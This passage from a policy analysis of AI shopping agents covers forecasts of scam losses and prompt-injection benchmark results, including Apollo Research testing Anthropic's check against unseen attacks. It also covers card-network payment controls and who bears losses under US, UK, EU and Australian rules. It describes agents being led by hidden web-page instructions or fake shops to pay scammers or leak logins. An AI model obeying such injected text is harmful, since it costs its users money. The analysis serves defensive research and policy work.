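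The growth rates in the bottom two rows can't continue for long. If agents made 0.5% of purchases in 2026, they would make 98% a year later at Forter's rate. Much of the growth also came from new products. Muse didn't exist in 2025 and placed 53% of the agent orders in the week of Black Friday, so without it the increase would have been roughly 93-fold.

Shopify's figure is the most useful because it is the lowest, and even that growth is much faster than people learn. To keep total harm from rising, people would have to halve their susceptibility every seven months. That is about four times as fast as the phishing tests suggest people learn, and twelve times as fast as the surveys suggest.

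### What the formula leaves out

Growth must eventually slow, because agents' share of purchases can't exceed 100%. If the share kept multiplying by 3.3 each year, it would rise from 0.5% to 59% in four years and reach the limit during the fifth. Growth could stop much earlier if retailers block agents or there is a frightening scandal.

Other omissions make the forecast too optimistic. Scammers have little reason to design a shop for agents that make one purchase in 200, but more reason if agents make one in ten. If attacks on each agent increase in proportion to the number of agents, the growth term counts twice:

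**harm ÷ harm today = 2^(2t/T − t/h)**

At Shopify's rate, harm would then be eight to ten times as high after a year. Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, cited an article reporting that 4,000 new shopping websites appeared in the first eight days of November 2026, and that scammers ran a fifth of them. The claim is second-hand, and those sites were presumably built mainly for human shoppers rather than AI agents.

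The sums at stake may also be rising. Muse's users wanted to spend so much that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had Stripe raise the credit limits. The average agent order in Forter's network was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. But according to the Chinese report, agents account for 0.4% of the world's online transactions and only 0.2% of their value, which implies that agent orders are half the average size. The two sources probably cover different kinds of shops, so it isn't clear whether a typical agent purchase is larger or smaller than a person's.

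Longer tasks add to the exposure because an agent that works for longer usually reads more material from strangers. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual Codex users who delegated at least one job that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

Finally, some of the harm that comes through agents replaces harm people would have suffered anyway. Someone who lets an agent shop for them no longer encounters fake shops directly. If the agent is better at avoiding those shops than its user was, total scam losses fall even as losses through agents rise. Nobody knows yet whether agents are better at this.

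### If the model is the learner

How fast people learn may also matter less than how fast their agents improve. Users don't need to get better at spotting fake shops if their agents do, and developers can release an improved model every few months. The improved model protects someone who began delegating yesterday as well as someone with years of practice, unlike a habit, which each person has to learn.

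Comparisons between model generations support this forecast for prompt injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, far fewer attacks succeeded against OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models than against their predecessors. If susceptibility in real use halved every six weeks, as it did for OpenAI's models on the benchmark, harm after a year would be less than 1% of today's level even with Shopify's growth.

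That is too optimistic, because criminals will write new attacks. A test of Anthropic's automated check gives a more cautious estimate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of attacks that the check had missed. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tried it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The repair clearly helped against new attacks, but it cut misses by about two fifths, while the newer models had cut their benchmark rates by more than two thirds.

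The evidence of improvement is much weaker for scams that use an ordinary story. In SEA's Chinese tasks, swindlers succeeded only about 7% less often against GPT-6 than against GPT-5.4. At that pace, halving their success rate would take about ten new generations, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

Developers could probably do better if they tried. A one-sentence warning prevented nearly all the deceptions in ScamWorld, so the models already had most of the information needed to avoid them. Retraining is therefore a plausible way to make models improve faster than scams do, but so far only the results on prompt injection show improvement from one generation of models to the next.

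### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The table compares the two forecasts at Shopify's growth rate and holds attacks and sums per order constant. It uses a half-life of four months for retraining, nearly three times as long as the benchmark suggests, to allow for attackers adapting.

| Who learns | Susceptibility halves every | Harm in late 2027 | Harm in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at the pace of the spam surveys | 7 years | 3.0× | 8.9× |
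| People, at the pace of the phishing tests | 2.3 years | 2.4× | 6.0× |
| Models | 4 months | 0.4× | 0.2× |

The amount lost per million dollars that agents spend is a better test of which forecast is right than total losses, because growth in use cancels out. It should fall by only 9–26% a year if people are the ones learning, and by almost 90% if models are. Total losses alone may not settle the question. If Oteh's tenfold growth comes true, they would rise by a quarter in 2027 even with models improving that fast (10 ÷ 8 = 1.25).

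Payment companies are best placed to measure this, since Stripe and Adyen already count agent orders. They would need to publish fraud rates for those orders, preferably next to the rates for people buying from the same shops. Records of which model placed each order would be even more useful, because they would help distinguish better models from human learning. Better models should reduce fraud for all users soon after a release, while if people are learning, experienced users should lose less than newcomers with the same agent.

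Researchers could also run ScamWorld and SEA unchanged on each new generation of models, and add a fresh set of scams to detect models that have only learned the old ones. If resistance improves on the old scams but not on the new ones, losses will probably track resistance to the new ones.

Low losses in 2027 would be only weak evidence that models can withstand attacks, because losses could still jump if someone finds an attack that works on most copies of a model.

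## Identity, payment and liability rules for agents that buy

An attack that works on every copy of a model does much less damage if no copy can spend more than $50. Card networks, banks and AI companies are building spending limits like this, along with ways to check which agent is paying and what its user asked for. These controls run outside the model, so they can still work after a scammer has fooled it, and most require no skill from the user.

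### One purchase through Mastercard Agent Pay

Agent Pay is Mastercard's payment system for AI agents. In one of its first Australian purchases, Mastercard reports, an agent running on the language model Matilda bought cinema tickets from Event Cinemas with a Commonwealth Bank debit card. In outline, such a purchase has five steps:

1. The company that runs the agent registers it with Mastercard. The agent's software can then sign its requests with a private key, and a shop can check the signature to tell the agent from an unknown bot.
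2. The user adds a card, and the bank confirms that it belongs to them. Mastercard issues a token, which is a substitute for the card number that only this agent can use.
3. The user approves an instruction, such as two tickets for Saturday at no more than A$50, with a fingerprint or face scan.
4. The agent's software gives the shop the token and a one-time code. The shop's bank passes them through Mastercard to the user's bank, which approves or declines the payment.
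5. The shop and both banks can see that an agent made the purchase, which helps if the user later disputes it.

The real card number never reaches the shop. If the user enters it in a secure form at the start, the model never receives it either, so a scam page can't get the model to reveal it.

Google and Mastercard have also announced Verifiable Intent, which is meant to prove what the user authorised. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* describes it as a cryptographic framework. When the user approves an instruction, the system creates a signed record, and any later change to the instruction would invalidate the signature.

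Visa Intelligent Commerce works in a similar way. Visa's protocol for recognizing agents ties each signature to one shop's domain and makes it expire quickly, so a criminal who copies it can't use it at another shop. Passkeys are also tied to a domain, which is why they defeat look-alike login pages.

### What happens if the shop is a fake

Suppose the user has set a limit of A$50 and the agent ends up on a fraudulent ticket site.

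| What the fake shop or attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Saves the token and tries it at another shop | The payment fails |
| Charges A$400 | The payment fails because of the limit |
| Charges A$48 and sends no tickets | The payment goes through |
| Adds a A$10 "booking fee" that keeps the total under A$50 | The payment goes through |
| Gets the agent to type a real card number into a form | Agent Pay's checks don't apply |

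The third row is the ordinary fake shop. The payment passes because the agent is genuine, the token is valid and the user did ask for tickets. Tokens address the less common failure in the ScamWorld tests, where agents paid scammers far more often than they gave away secrets. Tokens would help more with fake login and checkout pages whose only suspicious feature is the address.

A user who notices that the tickets haven't come can ask their bank to reverse the payment. The money comes back from the shop's bank, which usually bears the loss if the shop has vanished. Banks that serve shops therefore have a reason to check who is opening an account, much as the British refund rules give receiving banks a reason to look for mule accounts. A scammer can avoid both the reversal and the checks by shops' banks by persuading the agent to pay by bank transfer, as in ScamWorld's $150 rental deposit.

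Checks on sellers are much less developed than checks on agents. The Green Sheet reports that Ask Silver, a British scam-detection service, found fake versions of established British retailers among the shops ChatGPT recommended. PayPal automatically made millions of its existing merchants available to AI shoppers and treated PayPal membership as a sign that they were legitimate. This is better than no check, but a PayPal account doesn't prove that a shop is the retailer it resembles.

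### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint statement, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. Commonwealth Bank owns ASB, so the six signatories are not all independent of each other.

International banks warned that AI shopping agents were developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They said customers were keen on agents but worried about wrong purchases, overspending and scams, and didn't know who would help if something went wrong (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). The banks objected to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, or that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта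 могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026) adds that the banks fear criminals will impersonate both agents and shops, and that merchants will face a surge of disputed payments.

Their five principles are transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between systems. They specifically want a rule requiring an agent to disclose its involvement in a transaction. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes another request, for an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after the payment.

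Banks have good reason to want these records because they handle the complaints. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that American banks have already detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. An agent that logs in with the customer's password can look like the customer or like a thief. Banks also have a commercial interest, because they would lose card payment fees if agents chose cheaper methods.

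### How payment networks and AI companies responded

The card networks largely answer that they are already building what the banks want. Five days before the statement, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks from agents. The two companies were also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know your agent" protocol. Pizzolato (2026) pointed out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were moving ahead while the banks were still calling for standards.

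In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Mastercard's digital chief, Pablo Fourez, argues that people will let agents pay for them only after gaining confidence through experience. But successful purchases from familiar shops don't show how an agent would treat a fake shop. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control in the agentic world* reports that most financial institutions, which are Mastercard's own customers, expect fraud to rise significantly as agents buy more.

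AI companies have responded mainly through technical standards. Google launched a payment protocol for agents, and OpenAI soon followed with one it developed with Stripe, according to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*. Both came before the banks' statement. OpenAI has since scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT and now sends buyers to merchants' and partners' apps to pay. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* attributes this partly to a lack of trust. The change also leaves more of the payment risk with companies that already handle payments. Neither protocol commits an AI company to refund a user whose agent pays a scammer.

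### Does the payment count as authorised?

In most countries, a bank must refund a payment the customer didn't authorise but has much weaker duties when the customer did. The laws date from before AI agents, so it is often unclear which side of the line an agent's payment falls on. Three cases are worth separating:

- The user asks for tickets, and the agent buys them from a fake shop. The user authorised the purchase, although the seller lied.
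- The agent gives a thief the user's bank login, and the thief moves the money. The user probably didn't authorise this.
- A hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent send money the user never asked it to send. This is the hardest case, because a stranger chose the payment but the user's own agent made it.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from consumer accounts. Under its rules, customers who give another person the means to pay are liable for whatever that person does with it, even beyond what they allowed, until they tell the bank to stop. If a hidden instruction makes an AI agent send an unwanted payment, the customer bears the loss if the agent is treated like a person who was lent the card, but the bank bears it if the attacker is treated like a thief who stole the card. CBA, the trade association for American consumer banks,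 concluded after a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that the existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agents.

Credit cards protect shoppers more than debit cards do, because US law lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, while debit card holders depend more on the card networks' own rules. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a panel that discussed this difference, and reports a New York enforcement attorney's argument that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

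Citi, PNC and Citizens have taken the opposite view and now tell customers that they are liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to a blog post, *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). The banks' actual terms may be narrower. A contract can't remove rights the Act gives customers, so such terms matter most where the law is unclear. Regulators are reportedly examining banks' liability policies on agents (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

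In the United Kingdom, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment, and a record showing that someone used the right credentials doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented. If the customer did authorise a bank transfer, the compulsory refund rules for scams may apply. Those rules describe a fraudster who deceives the *consumer*, so a bank could argue that they don't apply when a scammer deceives only the agent. The customer could reply that the money still went to someone they never meant to pay. Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (RUSI, December 2026) argues that regulation has yet to catch up with fraud aimed at the AI instead of the person.

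The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, set out its position on AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The guidance covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks. According to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and start moving money, borrowing or investing. Companies have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation, and a product may come to need it as it gains new abilities.

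British and EU law already covers licensed companies that start bank transfers on a customer's behalf. If a transfer turns out to be unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, and the company must repay the bank if it was at fault. An AI company that took on this role would face a limited form of provider liability, covering only unauthorised payments.

In the European Union, banks must also refund unauthorised payments, but current rules give customers no general right to a refund for transfers they were scammed into authorising. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on the outline of new rules that would require refunds when a scammer impersonates the customer's bank. That requirement wouldn't help someone whose agent paid a fake shop.

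Australia's industry code on electronic payments doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if someone made it with the customer's knowledge and consent. This may cover payments made by an AI agent. Customers who gave the agent their bank password may have broken the bank's security rules, which can make them liable for the loss. The Scams Prevention Framework, passed in 2025, provides for compensation when a company fails in its duty to prevent scams. It was designed to apply first to banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, so it may not cover an AI company that sells a shopping agent.

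| Who probably bears the loss | A thief uses a login the agent leaked | The agent pays a fake shop by card | The agent sends a scammer a bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank | The shop or its bank, if the dispute succeeds | The customer |
| United Kingdom | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent | The shop or its bank, if the dispute succeeds | Possibly the two banks, under the refund rules |
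| European Union | The bank, unless the customer was grossly negligent | The shop or its bank, if the dispute succeeds | The customer |
| Australia | The bank, or the customer who shared a password | The shop or its bank, if the dispute succeeds | The customer, unless a company failed in its duties |

These are predictions about how old rules would apply, and a court or ombudsman could decide differently. Users who can choose how an agent pays are safest if they allow only card payments, preferably by credit card.

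GLEIF (2026), from an organization that issues identity codes to companies, argues that existing law can allocate these losses and that only practical proof of the authority a user gave is missing. This seems half right, since a signed instruction would show that an agent with permission to spend A$50 had spent A$300. But under the American rule about lending someone a card, the customer could still be liable for the whole A$300, even with that proof.

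### Old protections and their counterparts

Each of the main defences against email fraud and payment scams has a possible counterpart for agents.

| Earlier protection | Counterpart for agents | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Signatures that identify the agent | Exists, but many shops don't check them | Large email providers got millions of domains to comply within months |
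| Sender authentication | Proof that a shop is the retailer it appears to be | Mostly missing | Agents often trusted look-alike addresses in tests |
| Logins tied to a domain | Tokens and passwords the model never sees | Exists for cards in some schemes | Security keys blocked every attack in Google's 2019 study |
| Payment holds | Spending limits, and delays for new payees | Limits exist, delays for agents are mostly missing | Limits cap each loss by design |
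| Bank warnings | Approval only when important terms change | Partial | A one-sentence reminder cut deception from 25% to about 1% |
| Compulsory refunds | Liability for the AI provider | Mostly missing | Scam payments in Britain fell 21%, partly for other reasons |

The evidence for most of these counterparts comes from the older protections or from laboratory tests. No one has yet shown that the payment schemes reduce fraud, because purchases by agents are too new.

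Spending limits have the clearest effect. If an attack took $500 from each of a million agents, a $100 limit on each agent would prevent four fifths of the loss, even if no one detected the attack. The limit has to apply to total spending per day or month as well as to each purchase, or an attacker could take $100 five times.

Payment delays may be easier to accept when an agent does the buying. A customer at a checkout resents waiting, but someone who has asked an agent to buy a kettle may not care whether it pays now or tomorrow morning. A bank could hold the first payment to any new shop overnight while it checks for complaints. Scam sites often disappear within days, so some would be gone before the bank released the money.

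Software can also enforce approval of important terms without relying on the model to notice them. Britain and the EU already require banks to tie the customer's approval of many online payments to a specific amount and payee, so changing either makes the approval invalid. The same rule could stop an agent with permission to pay a hotel from sending a deposit to the owner's private account. It wouldn't catch terms that appear only in the text, such as a deposit that doesn't count towards the rental, unless the model or another program read them.

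### Would liability make AI companies more careful?

British banks built new fraud controls when they had to pay for scams. The incentive for AI companies may be weaker. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 starts on a scam site, the average order is $218, and a warning in the agent's instructions cuts the deception rate from 25% to 1%. The warning then saves

**0.001 × 0.24 × $218 ≈ 5 cents per purchase**

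In ScamWorld, the warning also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 97%. If the company earned an illustrative 2% commission on each order, losing 3% of orders would cost it

**0.03 × 0.02 × $218 ≈ 13 cents per purchase**

So a company that was liable for every scam would still earn more by leaving the warning out. The result changes if more than about one purchase in 400 starts on a scam site, or if the agent refers doubtful orders to the user and most of those orders go ahead. A company might also keep the warning to protect its reputation. Liability would therefore work better with a minimum standard, such as a required check on unfamiliar shops.

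Liability rules would also have to cover several companies at once, because one may train the model, another may sell the agent and a third may run the shop's checkout. Britain's practice of splitting reimbursement between the sending and receiving banks is a useful precedent because victims don't have to prove which bank was at fault before they are repaid.

### Cost, lock-in and approvals nobody reads

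Small shops may find these costs hard to justify. If agents account for 0.5% of a shop's $1 million in annual sales, they bring in $5,000. At a 10% profit margin, that is $500 a year, so a $5,000 upgrade to recognize agents would take ten years to pay for itself. If agents accounted for 10% of sales, it would take six months. Shops that wait still face risk. IXOPAY, a payment software company, argues that card issuers won't share the risk of agents' purchases until they can verify them, so merchants bear it by default. In a survey of 100 senior staff at British online retailers, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* found that most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

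The second objection is that payment networks could use safety to lock in customers. Email authentication relies on open standards that any provider can use without paying the others. Visa and Mastercard run their own schemes, decide which agents can take part and earn money when people pay by card. In a survey Visa commissioned in May 2026, 23% of Americans trusted AI to handle payments, but 61% did if Visa secured the payments. That result helps Visa's marketing, but it also suggests that a new payment company might struggle to compete.

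IXOPAY counts about half a dozen protocols now developing in parallel, and warns that a shop that supports only one may be unable to track purchases made through the others. IXOPAY has an interest in this warning because it sells a product meant to connect the protocols. Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that about two dozen companies have joined a group to standardise authorisation and other risk controls. But the group includes the dominant card networks and could write standards that favour cards, so the compatibility the six banks call for would need to cover bank transfers and other payment methods too.

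The third objection is that people may approve a payment without reading what they are approving, and a fingerprint scan proves only that they approved it. Most of Anthropic's testers accepted even a clearly dangerous command when asked to approve it. The scan could even leave users worse off, because a bank that holds a signed approval has a stronger case for refusing a refund.

Payment schemes can reduce this problem by requiring approval less often. An agent that makes 20 purchases a month would send 240 requests a year if each purchase needed approval. If it asked only about new shops, unusual payment methods and large sums, it might send a dozen, and each would signal that something had changed. Regulators could also decide that a quick tap on a screen full of terms isn't enough to make the customer liable, which would give companies a reason to design requests that people read.
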